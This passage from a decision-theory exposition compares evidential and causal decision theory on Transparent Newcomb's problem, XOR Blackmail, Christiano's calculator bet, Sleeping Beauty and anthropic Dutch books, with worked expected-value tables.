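| Never pays | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Once John has seen the dim light, being someone who pays is better news whichever colour it is. Before he sees any light, though, being a payer makes no difference to his chance of torture. The tower rule allows this because payers see red with probability 0.545 instead of 0.5. If John had to decide before the first light, under EDT he should keep his dollar. His case is therefore another foreseeable change of mind, although he has a choice to make only when the light is red.

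The case also requires a correlation between John's choices in the two rounds, though Isaacs and Levinstein say that he needn't be certain of it. They also argue that an evidentialist can't avoid the problem by saying that John notices his inclination to pay before he acts, and so already has the evidence that paying would give him. The correlation is with what he actually chooses. The verdict would plausibly change if an act had to still look best once the agent was sure she would do it. Isaacs and Levinstein reject such requirements mainly because in some problems no act would satisfy them.

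An evidentialist who decides what to do before she sees any light can refuse to pay and still take one box in the original Newcomb's problem, where she observes nothing before she chooses. So the case doesn't show that she should adopt the causal formula. It is a much bigger problem for an evidentialist who insists on choosing by her updated credences. She could reply, as Ahmed and Price did about the Yankees, that the relevant averages are those among people with the same evidence. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, the captors torture a smaller share of the payers. But overall the captors torture just as many payers as non-payers, and the payers are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein use Ahmed and Price's own argument against them here. They argue that an evidentialist who pays chooses what is foreseeably worse, because everyone can see that people who don't pay do better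 on average.

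## Transparent Newcomb's problem

An evidentialist who can refuse to look into the opaque box will refuse, as she does in Viewcomb. In Transparent Newcomb's problem, she sees the contents of both boxes before she can choose anything. According to both updating EDT and CDT, she should then take the extra $1,000. People who follow either theory can expect to do badly, which is awkward for evidentialists who argue against CDT by asking why causalists aren't rich.

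### Where the case comes from

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, described an early version in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the $1,000 in the other box. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, discusses a version without boxes, adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1 million into her account if he predicted that she would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. In the transparent form, he also tells her whether he made the deposit, so she knows her balance and only has to decide whether to add $1,000 to it.

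Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, described a version with transparent boxes in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw the million. Suppose she would leave the $1,000 in that case, but the predictor wrongly forecasts that she would take it and leaves the other box empty. She can then sensibly take both boxes, and the forecast is still wrong because it was about what she would do if she saw the million.

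(The word "transparent" has another use in this literature. As Greene points out, Derek Parfit and David Gauthier use it for an agent whose choices other people can predict.)

### What the predictor forecasts

In the standard problem, the agent makes one choice and the predictor forecasts it. An agent who can see the contents has to settle what to do if the million is there and what to do if it isn't, so she has four policies. "He fills the box if he predicts one-boxing" could then mean any of these:

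- The full-box rule: he fills the box if he predicts that she would one-box on seeing it full.
- The both-cases rule: he fills the box if he predicts that she would one-box whatever she saw.
- The actual-choice rule: he fills the box if he predicts that she will in fact one-box.

Drescher uses the full-box rule, and so does Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work. Suppose that whichever question the predictor asks about the agent, he has a 99% probability of answering it correctly, whatever the true answer is. Her policies then have these expected payoffs:

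| Policy | Full-box rule | Both-cases rule | Actual-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if full | $990,010 | $10,990 | undetermined |
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box only if full | $10,010 | $10,010 | impossible |

Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are worth the same as one-boxing and two-boxing in the standard problem, under all three rules. The other two figures for the full-box rule come from these sums:

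One-box only if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-box only if full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010

Under the full-box rule, what she would do with an empty box doesn't affect whether she gets one. She may as well take the $1,000 if the box is empty, which adds $10 to the value of her policy. Under the both-cases rule, a policy of taking it would be disastrous, because the predictor fills the box only for people it predicts would leave the $1,000 even when they see an empty box. Leaving the $1,000 is harder to defend, since anyone who sees an empty box and follows that policy gets nothing.

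The actual-choice rule doesn't work for every agent. As Arbital points out, someone might two-box on seeing a full box and one-box on seeing an empty one. If the predictor expects her to one-box, he fills the box and she takes both. If he expects her to two-box, he leaves it empty and she takes only that box. Either way, his prediction is wrong. If someone instead one-boxes only when the box is full, either prediction about her would come true, and the rule doesn't determine which one he makes.

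The full-box rule avoids this, but it makes the predictor's accuracy hard to check. In Arbital's version, the predictor has played a couple of dozen games, and everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some of the people who saw an empty box indignantly insisted that they would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full. Arbital's answer is that they are probably wrong about themselves, because the predictor was right in every game that could test him. But those games test only his forecasts of one-boxing. A predictor who filled the box for a few obvious one-boxers and left it empty for everyone else would have the same record, and many of the indignant people would be right. The 99% in the table covers forecasts of both one-boxing and two-boxing, so such a record can't establish it.

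Parfit's hitchhiker is closely parallel to Transparent Newcomb's problem. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they get there. Once she is in town, she has nothing to gain by paying. Being in town corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. The driver has to use something like the full-box rule, since an agent he leaves in the desert never gets to choose whether to pay.

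### After she sees the million

Suppose that the predictor uses the full-box rule and the agent sees $1,000,000. Her credence that the box is full is then 1 whichever act she supposes, so V(one-box & full) is $1,000,000 and V(two-box & full) is $1,001,000. Updating EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, as does CDT, because the causal formula also gives the full box a probability of 1. Before she looked, learning that she would two-box on seeing a full box would have been evidence that the box was empty. Now that she has seen the money, it can only be evidence that the predictor has made a mistake, which does not reduce her payoff.

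Seeing a full box is still evidence about what she will do. If she thought beforehand that she was equally likely to take or leave the $1,000, seeing the million should make her 99% confident that she will leave it. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a way to exploit this. An agent who has until evening to choose could resolve to one-box only if the stock market rises that day. A full box in the morning is then evidence that the market will rise, and she could make far more than a million by trading on it. But the evidence about what she will do doesn't affect her choice between the two acts, because V measures how well each act would turn out, not how likely she is to do it.

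The verdict in favour of two-boxing depends heavily on her being certain of what she sees. Suppose that she has a small probability m of misreading the box, taking an empty one for full or a full one for empty, and that the predictor forecasts what she would do if the box looked full to her. If she is someone who would then take both, the box is really empty with probability 0.99. The box therefore looks full to her for one of two reasons:

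It is empty and she misreads it: 0.99 × m

It is full and she reads it correctly: 0.01 × (1 − m)

When m is small, her credence that the box is empty, given that it looks full and she takes both boxes, is about 99 × m. Given that it looks full and she takes only one, her credence is about m/99. One-boxing has the higher news value when these differ by more than 0.001, which requires m to be above about 1 in 99,000. So an evidentialist who would misread one box in 50,000 should leave the $1,000. If she then counts the banknotes and becomes more confident that they are there, she should take it. A causalist should take the $1,000 in both cases, because her choice does not affect the contents, however unsure she is of her eyesight. The two theories therefore agree about the transparent case only if the agent's eyesight is almost perfect.

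### Commitments and blindfolds

An updating evidentialist with reliable eyesight can foresee that she will take both boxes if she sees the million. Under the full-box rule, that policy is worth $11,000 to her before she looks, while the best policy is worth $990,010. She would therefore pay up to $979,010 for something that made her leave the $1,000 if she saw the million, such as a contract that fined her $2,000 for taking it. The predictor would have to foresee the contract. A causalist would pay as much to sign before the predictor made his forecast, but nothing afterwards. An evidentialist would still sign after the forecast, provided she had not yet seen the boxes and her signing was evidence of what he had predicted.

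A blindfold looks like a simpler remedy, since it stops her from seeing the million and changing her mind. It works under the actual-choice rule, because the predictor then forecasts the choice she makes while blindfolded. This puts her back in the standard problem, where one-boxing is worth $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, as long as the predictor expected her to wear it.

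Under the full-box rule, the blindfold is useless. The predictor predicts what she would do if she saw the million, and covering her eyes doesn't change that. If she is known to be an updating evidentialist, the box is empty with probability 0.99 whether or not she wears a blindfold. One-boxing blindfolded is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and two-boxing blindfolded is worth $11,000, so she would still take both boxes. The only exception is an agent who doesn't know what she would do if she saw the million and who treats her blindfolded choice as evidence of it.

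Under the both-cases rule, the blindfold fails for the same reason, and the contract is harder to write. A contract that covered only a full box would leave her with a policy worth $10,990, $10 less than with no contract. She needs a contract that also stops her from taking the $1,000 when the other box is empty.

So not looking helps her in Viewcomb but not in Drescher's version, where she has to change what she would do if she did look. She could do that by signing a binding contract, or by being the sort of agent who carries out the policy she would have chosen beforehand, which is the idea behind updateless choice.

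### Is it rational to leave the $1,000?

The two-boxer's argument is simpler here than in the standard problem, because she doesn't have to reason about what the box might contain. She can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and money is all she cares about. Arntzenius reportedly calls people who would one-box in this situation "insane". Greene, who mentions the remark, thinks it misses their reasons.

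In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle used in the usual argument for two-boxing. They instead defend two-boxing with a principle that connects rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. This principle clearly applies when both boxes are transparent, because the agent can see the actual value of each act.

The opposing argument is that people who reason like this are predictably poor. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they can expect $11,000, while those who would leave the $1,000 can expect about $990,000. Arbital considers the case important for this reason. Evidentialists are as poor as causalists in the transparent case, even though many people think of EDT as the theory for those who take "why ain'cha rich?" seriously. In the standard problem, defenders of two-boxing usually reply that the riches were never available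 to two-boxers, and an evidentialist who two-boxes here has to say much the same about herself.

In Gallow's dialogue, an evidentialist, Erica, and a causalist, Chloe, discuss a game show in which contestants see two transparent cups. The right cup always holds $10, and the left holds $100 if the show's predictor expected the contestant to take only that cup. Erica and Chloe both find the left cup empty. Another contestant, Fred, finds $100 in his and leaves the $10. Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10, even though he ended up richer than she did. She thinks that riches are evidence of rationality only among people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, credences and values. Fred's evidence was different from hers because he could see $100.

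With this restriction, Erica can still taunt Chloe about the opaque box, where they have the same evidence. Chloe wants a stricter comparison, between people with the same amount of money in front of them. The two standards coincide when the cups are transparent, since people with the same evidence then see the same money. Erica's position is therefore consistent, but she can no longer appeal simply to who ends up rich.

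Greene thinks the restriction concedes too much. He defends "success-first" decision theories, which judge a way of choosing by how well it turns out for the people who use it. He uses the transparent case to argue that EDT fails this test, because evidentialists' success in the standard problem doesn't generalize. In a world full of transparent problems, followers of some other theory could ask both evidentialists and causalists why they aren't rich.

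Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a drug, and takes the dispute over Newcomb's problem to be about which variable the experiment should manipulate. One experiment varies the act, holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, and shows that taking the $1,000 makes people $1,000 richer, whether or not they can see the million. Another varies the agent's decision theory, lets the predictor respond to the difference, and shows that agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get a million in both the opaque and transparent versions. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that someone can one-box without adopting the evidential formula. On his account, an evidentialist would one-box only when the box is opaque, because her experiment measures the average return to each act while holding fixed only what is evidentially independent of the act.

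One might object that this kind of success is too easy to rig. Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists at which causalists choose from a five-star menu and evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT, because the guests faced different choices. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that rewards not depend on which theory the agent holds, just as the deaths of flu patients don't show that a drug is ineffective if someone poisoned everyone who took it. Newcomb's problem meets Greene's requirement because the predictor responds only to whether the agent will one-box, not to why. For the same reason, Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality as such.

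That answers the charge of rigging, but Schwarz's point about different choices remains. Someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box don't have the same options, even if the difference comes from what each would have done. By Greene's standard, that difference counts in favour of the one-boxer's theory, but only if the theory could have influenced the prediction. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, Greene says, the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her rationality. An agent who accepts Greene's standard may therefore need to know when and how the predictor made his forecast before she can decide whether to take $1,000 she can see.

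*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* points out that the appeal to success also assumes that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. The essay quotes Yudkowsky's version, that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". A two-boxer who finds an empty box may well wish that she had been disposed to leave the $1,000, but she can still deny that it would be rational to leave it if the million were there. The transparent case makes her denial more plausible, since leaving the $1,000 now has a known cost and no benefit left to discover. It also means that the advantage of a policy of leaving it can't be dismissed as an effect of ignorance. People seem to weigh these two facts very differently, and the numbers in the table don't settle which should count for more.

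Greene mentions a principle that counts against evidentialists who want to one-box when the box is opaque and two-box when it is transparent. The principle comes from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve and closely resembles the reflection principle for preferences. Applied to facts that the agent's act can't influence, it requires the same choice in both versions. Causalists satisfy it by always taking both boxes. Greene notes that always taking one box satisfies it too, so the principle doesn't show which of her two choices the evidentialist should change.

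### Might she be the predictor's simulation?

Some people think that even a causalist has a reason to leave the $1,000, because she can't be sure that the million in front of her is real. Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* argues that an agent could let her choice depend on anything about herself, such as whether the names in a childhood memory have an odd number of letters, so a reliable predictor of her choice must be able to predict everything else about her. Aaronson infers that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of her, and asks how she could know that she isn't the copy.

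Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider the standard problem when she gives a credence of 0.5 each to being the copy and being the real agent. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if she is the copy, and costs her $1,000 if she is the real agent. By the causal formula, one-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

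The argument carries over to the transparent case under the full-box rule, since the predictor has to show the copy a full box. Suppose that the real agent will one-box if her box is full and take both if it is empty. By one-boxing, the copy raises the real agent's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If s is her credence that she is the copy, one-boxing is better by

s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

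which is positive whenever s is above 1 in 1,000. An agent who sees an empty box, on the other hand, knows that she is real, because this predictor never shows a copy an empty box. She can take the $1,000 with a clear conscience. A causalist who is unsure whether she is a copy can thus arrive at the best policy in the table without ignoring anything she has seen.

She needs several assumptions to reach that conclusion, though. The copy will never spend any money, so the agent has to care about what the real agent gets even if she is the copy. The copy's experiences must also be indistinguishable from the real agent's. And the predictor must work by simulation. Aaronson's argument supports this last assumption for a predictor who can handle any way of choosing that an agent might invent, but most people don't choose by counting letters, and someone might reach 99% accuracy with a good questionnaire.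 Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates her, on the grounds that what matters is whether something behaves as she does. That is much more contentious than the claim that she might be a detailed copy.

The size of s also depends on disputed questions about self-locating belief (belief about who or when one is). Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an opaque box and a predictor who is 75% accurate. He tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box at random, and on tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box according to the copy's choice. There is one agent on heads and two on tails, the real one and the copy. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in each result of the toss, so they assign 1/4 to being the copy. "Thirders" divide their credence equally among the three possible agents, so they assign 1/3.

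Either credence favours one-boxing with the usual prizes, but they lead to different choices if the small prize is, say, $400,000. Before the forecast, one-boxing is the better policy, since it is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A thirder who uses the causal formula also one-boxes, since 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000. A halfer who uses it two-boxes, since 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000. Whether CDT matches the best prior policy therefore depends on how she counts copies.

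Cooper and colleagues ask how far the match between CDT and the best prior policy extends if we count in the thirder's way. The best prior policy is the one that an evidentialist would pick beforehand. In their models, other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depend on the agent's policy through a mathematical function. If the function is a suitable polynomial, they can model the dependence exactly with simulations, and CDT then permits every best prior policy. If it is merely continuous, they can approximate it with a series of simulation models. For differentiable functions, they also give a rule for self-locating beliefs that doesn't mention simulations, and CDT again permits every best prior policy.

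These results show that CDT permits the best prior policy, but it may also permit worse ones. For some functions with sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy in every case. The proofs also assume that, given everyone's policies, actions at different times are statistically independent, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results can fail without this assumption.

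In their main setting, the agent's policy also can't vary with the state she is in, whereas in the transparent case she can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. The full-box version fits their setting if we assume that she will take both boxes when one is empty. Her only remaining choice is then what to do when she sees a million, and the copy and the real agent choose the same way. The both-cases rule leaves two choices open, so it doesn't fit as easily.

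### A predictor who never errs

With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, both policies that one-box on a full box pay $1,000,000. Always two-boxing pays $1,000, and two-boxing only if the box is full pays nothing. Choosing a policy is easy, but it is less clear what the agent has left to decide once she sees the million. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that if the predictor is perfect, anyone who sees a full box must one-box. Taken literally, the description leaves her only one possible act.

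Two-boxing on a full box is still a coherent policy, even though an agent who holds it will never see a full box. The predictor works out, perhaps by simulating her, that she would take both boxes if she saw a full one, so he leaves the real box empty and she gets only $1,000. If he does simulate her, only the simulation sees a full box.

For an agent who follows updating EDT, two-boxing after seeing the million has probability zero, so its news value is undefined, as it is for any act she is certain not to do. Arbital avoids this problem by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong next time. One could instead try to extend the verdict for imperfect predictors to a perfect one by letting the error rate shrink towards zero. If the agent's eyesight is perfect, two-boxing on a full box is better by $1,000 at every error rate above zero, and therefore also in the limit. But if she has any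 chance of misreading the box, and the predictor never errs about what she would do when it looks full, then taking both boxes would show that the box is really empty. Two-boxing would be worth $1,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. Her choice under EDT therefore depends on whether she thinks it more likely that the predictor erred or that she misread the box.

A causalist still takes both boxes if she is sure that the million she sees is real. She takes the money's presence as settled, so she concludes that if she took both, she would have $1,001,000 and the predictor would have been wrong. This is consistent with her believing that he is never wrong only if she is certain that she won't take both.

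## Paying for good news and counting evidence twice

Updating EDT and CDT do equally badly in Transparent Newcomb's problem, so a causalist can't hold that case against evidentialists in particular. In XOR Blackmail, only the evidentialist loses money. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.)

### XOR Blackmail

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites. Her credence that it is true is 1%, and if it is, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether she has termites. He also forecasts what she would do if she got a letter from him asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if one of these is true, and otherwise sends nothing:

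- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule but doesn't tell her which of the two is true.

Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, the house has no termites, and if she refuses, it does. The news values are therefore:

V(pay & letter) = −$1,000

V(refuse & letter) = −$1,000,000

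So an updating evidentialist pays. But the termites were either there or not before the predictor wrote to her, and her $1,000 does nothing about them. The waste is clear if we compare policies before any letter arrives:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving a letter | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

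Paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The probability of termites is 1% under both policies, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A payer gets the letter if and only if she has no termites, which has probability 0.99. A refuser gets it if and only if she has termites, which has probability 0.01. Her policy changes when the letter comes and what it means, but not whether she has termites.

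Suppose an evidentialist knows, before any letter arrives, that she would pay. She would give up to $990 to have the post office return the predictor's letters unopened, because a letter would lead her to spend $1,000 without making the house any more likely to be clean. This is odd, since a letter would also be the best news she could get about her house.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) introduced the case with larger sums in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An automated stock trader expects to lose $150 million if a scandal forces a company's chief executive to resign, and it assigns the scandal a probability of 0.4%. A researcher who can predict the trader's actions from its source code asks for $100 million under the same rule. A policy of refusing costs the trader $0.6 million in expectation, compared with $100.2 million for a policy of paying.

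Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma* objects to the name "blackmail", since the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening anyone. The entry also notes that he has no financial motive to write to refusers, except perhaps to keep up his reputation for honesty by sending some of them true letters. A refuser who gets one has a free warning about her termites. (Under the rule above, payers get the same warning from his silence, if they know that he is at work.)

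The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose he always knows about the termites but forecasts her response with 99% accuracy. If she gets the letter and pays, her credence in termites is about 0.0001. If she gets the letter and refuses, her credence is 0.5, because a refuser is as likely to have a clean house and a mistaken forecast (0.99 × 0.01) as an infested house and a correct forecast (0.01 × 0.99). Paying has a news value of about −$1,100 and refusing −$500,000. With these sums, she would pay even if the predictor's accuracy were only slightly above 51.3%.

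### Why self-knowledge doesn't help her

Supporters of functional decision theory particularly need a case like this, because they agree with evidentialists about Newcomb's problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2017) presents EDT as succeeding in a series of dilemmas where CDT fails, but failing in XOR Blackmail.

*Functional Decision Theory* points out that the usual appeal to an agent's knowledge of her own inclinations doesn't help here. Suppose she has the letter and is 99.9% sure that she will pay. She is then 99.9% sure that her house is clean, but refusing would still prove that it isn't. Paying is better news than refusing by $999,000, whatever her credence that she will pay, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. Requiring that an act still look best once she is confident of doing it doesn't help either, because paying meets that requirement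 for the same reason.

She would refuse if she were already certain of refusing, because paying would then have probability zero and no news value. But someone would first have to work out that refusing is right and convince her that she will refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* cites James Joyce's complaint that a theory that needs this kind of help can't be the correct account of rational choice.

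CDT and functional decision theory both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. They disagree about what would have happened if a refuser who has termites and has received the letter had paid. According to CDT, she would still have received the letter, and the predictor would have been wrong. According to functional decision theory, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. On both accounts she would still have had termites, so paying wouldn't have saved the house.

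An evidentialist can defend paying as Ahmed and Price defended betting on the Red Sox, by comparing only people with the same evidence. Among people who have the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. But among 100,000 payers and 100,000 refusers, termites infest 1,000 houses in each group, and the payers also send the predictor $99 million. Paying looks better among letter-holders only because the predictor wrote to the payers with clean houses and the refusers with infested ones.

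Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT commends the ostrich. They think their own case of the prisoner and the red light supports it more strongly, because it needs no exotic predictor and the prisoner himself tampers with the signal. But in XOR Blackmail, as in the prisoner's case, an evidentialist who chose her policy beforehand would refuse to pay.

### The calculator bet

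An updating evidentialist can also make terrible bets without any predictor, if there are enough copies of her. The AI researcher Paul Christiano devised a case about a calculator to show this. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) discusses it at length.

An agent has credence 1/2 in a mathematical statement X, for instance that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. She checks X on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it displays "true". Conditionalizing on this raises her credence in X to 0.99, so it seems she should risk up to $99 to win $1 if X is true.

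Now suppose that the universe is vast and contains N copies of her, each with the same question, the same bet and her own calculator. The calculators err independently. The agent cares about the total that all the copies win, and she is sure that every copy whose calculator displays "true" will choose as she does. If X is true, that is 0.99N copies, and if X is false, it is 0.01N. For a bet that wins $1 or loses $L,

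V(bet) = 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $L.

This is positive whenever L is below 9,801, so she will accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as if she were 99.99% sure of X.

If L is $1,000, she calculates that betting is worth about $0.88 for each of the N copies. But before the calculators answered, a policy of betting on "true" was worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N,

a loss of about $4.50 for each copy. By that calculation she should bet only if L is below 99.

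The extra factor of 99 comes from using the display twice. She first uses it to raise her odds on X to 99 to 1. She then counts the copies who share her evidence, and there are 99 times as many of them if X is true as if it is false. The second step is part of EDT for anyone who cares about the copies, because their bets are correlated with hers. Christiano concluded that she should skip the first step and use her original credence of 1/2.

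She gets this result only if she cares about the copies' winnings. If she cares only about her own, the number of copies doesn't matter and she bets at 99 to 1. Her choice also has to be correlated with the choices of the copies who saw "true" but not with those of the copies who saw "false". If all N copies will bet on their calculators' answers when she does, and those who saw "false" can bet against X on the same terms, then 0.99N win and 0.01N lose whether X is true or false. Her credence in X no longer matters, and she again bets at 99 to 1.

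The correlation needn't be strong. Suppose that if she bets, each other copy with the same display is only one percentage point more likely to bet. With 10,000 copies, her betting then means about 100 more bets if X is true and about 2 more if X is false, counting her own. She would accept odds of nearly 5,000 to 1.

### Evidence about which observer one is

It isn't obvious that the display should change her credence in X. With so many copies, at least one calculator was almost certain to display "true" whether or not X is true. So learning only that some copy sees "true" gives her almost no evidence about X, and whether learning that *she* sees "true" gives her more depends on her theory of self-locating belief.

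DiGiovanni compares three rules. Let w be a possible world, described without mentioning which observer is "I". Let n(e, w) be the number of observers in w who observe e, and n(w) the total number of observers in w. When the agent observes e, she multiplies her credence in each world by a factor and then rescales her credences so that they add up to 1.

- By the self-indication assumption (SIA), the factor is n(e, w), so she favours worlds in which many observers see what she sees.
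- By the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the widest reference class, the factor is n(e, w)/n(w), so she favours worlds in which a large share of observers see it. (The reference class is the group from which she treats herself as a random draw.)
- By SSA with the minimal reference class, the factor is 1 if anybody in w observes e, and 0 otherwise. She only rules out worlds in which nobody sees what she sees.

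Minimal SSA is close to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, under which the prisoner learns only that he sees red at least once. In the calculator case, the first two rules raise her credence in X to 0.99 if the number of observers doesn't depend on X, while minimal SSA leaves it at 1/2.

The Sleeping Beauty problem works the same way with smaller numbers. Scientists toss a fair coin after Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and erase her memory of Monday in between. Under SIA, her credence in tails when she wakes is 2/3, which is the thirder's answer, and under minimal SSA it is 1/2, which is the halfer's. Suppose that on each waking she can bet on tails. On the evidential formula she counts her bets on both days, and on the causal formula only the one she is making now. The longest odds she will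 accept depend on both rules:

| Belief rule and decision rule | Beauty's bet on tails | The calculator bet on X |
|---|---|---|
| SIA with EDT | 4 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Minimal SSA with EDT | 2 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| SIA with CDT | 2 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Minimal SSA with CDT | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Best policy beforehand | 2 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

With SIA and EDT, Beauty thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and also counts two winning bets if the coin lands tails, so she accepts odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. With minimal SSA and CDT, she doesn't count the second waking at all. With the other two combinations, she counts it once, as she would when choosing a policy on Sunday.

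This agreement extends beyond the two examples. According to Cooper and colleagues, Piccione and Rubinstein showed that when an agent's choice is correlated only with those of exact copies, the best prior policy is always compatible with CDT and thirding. For EDT with minimal SSA, DiGiovanni cites a proof by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024). It assumes that the agents who act as a given agent does are exactly those with the same evidence, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own.

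With SIA, an evidentialist can even buy good news by having copies made. Suppose she has $10 for a charity and cares only about how much it receives. She can donate the money or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. A machine can cheaply create 1,000 copies of her, all in exactly her present state of mind, and she can set it to run only if she wins. Before she takes account of her own existence, the ticket is worth $1. But given that she buys it and sets the machine, 1,001 observers are in her position if the ticket wins, and only one is if it loses. By SIA, her credence in winning is then

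(0.01 × 1,001)/(0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The plan has a news value of $91, so she buys the ticket. DiGiovanni accepts that "managing the anthropic news" like this is counterintuitive, but thinks it is no worse than what EDT already recommends in XOR Blackmail. DiGiovanni also doesn't think it matters whether anyone could build such a machine.

### Dutch books

Beauty's odds of 4 to 1 expose her to a Dutch book, and so to a certain loss. DiGiovanni takes the example from Briggs (2010). With the small change in it set at $1, the bets are as follows:

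| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered on each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 0.5 × $17 − 0.5 × $14 = $1.50, so she takes it whatever her view of self-locating belief. When she wakes, an evidentialist who uses SIA values the new bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6, or about $1.67. She takes this bet too and loses $2 in total however the coin lands.

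An evidentialist halfer turns down the waking bet because she values it at 0.5 × (−$19) + 0.5 × 2 × $6 = −$3.50. So does a causalist thirder, who values it at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $6, or about −$2.33. A causalist halfer also turns it down, but a different set of bets guarantees her a loss. Suppose the Sunday bet pays $13 on tails and costs $12 on heads, and each waking bet pays $11 on heads and costs $10 on tails. She values each bet at $0.50 when it is offered, so she accepts them all and loses a total of $1 on heads or $7 on tails.

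Vincent Conitzer (2017) also found a Dutch book against evidentialists who adopt minimal SSA. In his example, two Beauties share a bank account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room. Scientists toss coins to decide which rooms to build. They build only the white room with probability 1/4, only the black room with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. A Beauty whose room isn't built sleeps through the experiment.

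Briggs's bets work here if "one room" replaces heads and "both rooms" replaces tails. A Beauty who wakes in the white room can rule out the world with only a black room, even under minimal SSA, because nobody in that world sees white. Her credence that there are both rooms rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she assumes that the other Beauty, whose situation is symmetric, will make the same choice, she values the waking bet at about $1.67 and accepts it. The account then loses $2 whether there is one room or two.

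In this case the update on seeing white is ordinary conditionalization, which few people would want to give up. The problem arises because the colour of the room is evidence of how many Beauties are awake but is irrelevant to how they choose. The two Beauties have different evidence and still act alike, so the proof that favours minimal SSA doesn't apply. Beauty would avoid the problem if she thought her choice was no evidence of what the other Beauty would do, or if she calculated with her credences from before the experiment.

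DiGiovanni also argues that minimal SSA can make an evidentialist count the copies too little. In a case adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a bet that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. By minimal SSA, a person who finds that her jacket is red keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads, because somebody was going to get a red jacket either way. If she cares only about her own money, she values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the jackets were handed out, it was worth

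0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25

to her. Under SIA her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she rightly refuses. She would make the same mistake with minimal SSA if she cared about the others but doubted that they would choose as she does.

So an evidentialist who uses either minimal SSA or SIA will depart from the best prior policy in some cases. Whether she does depends on how strongly the copies' choices correlate with hers and how much she cares about the copies.

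### The case for updating anyway

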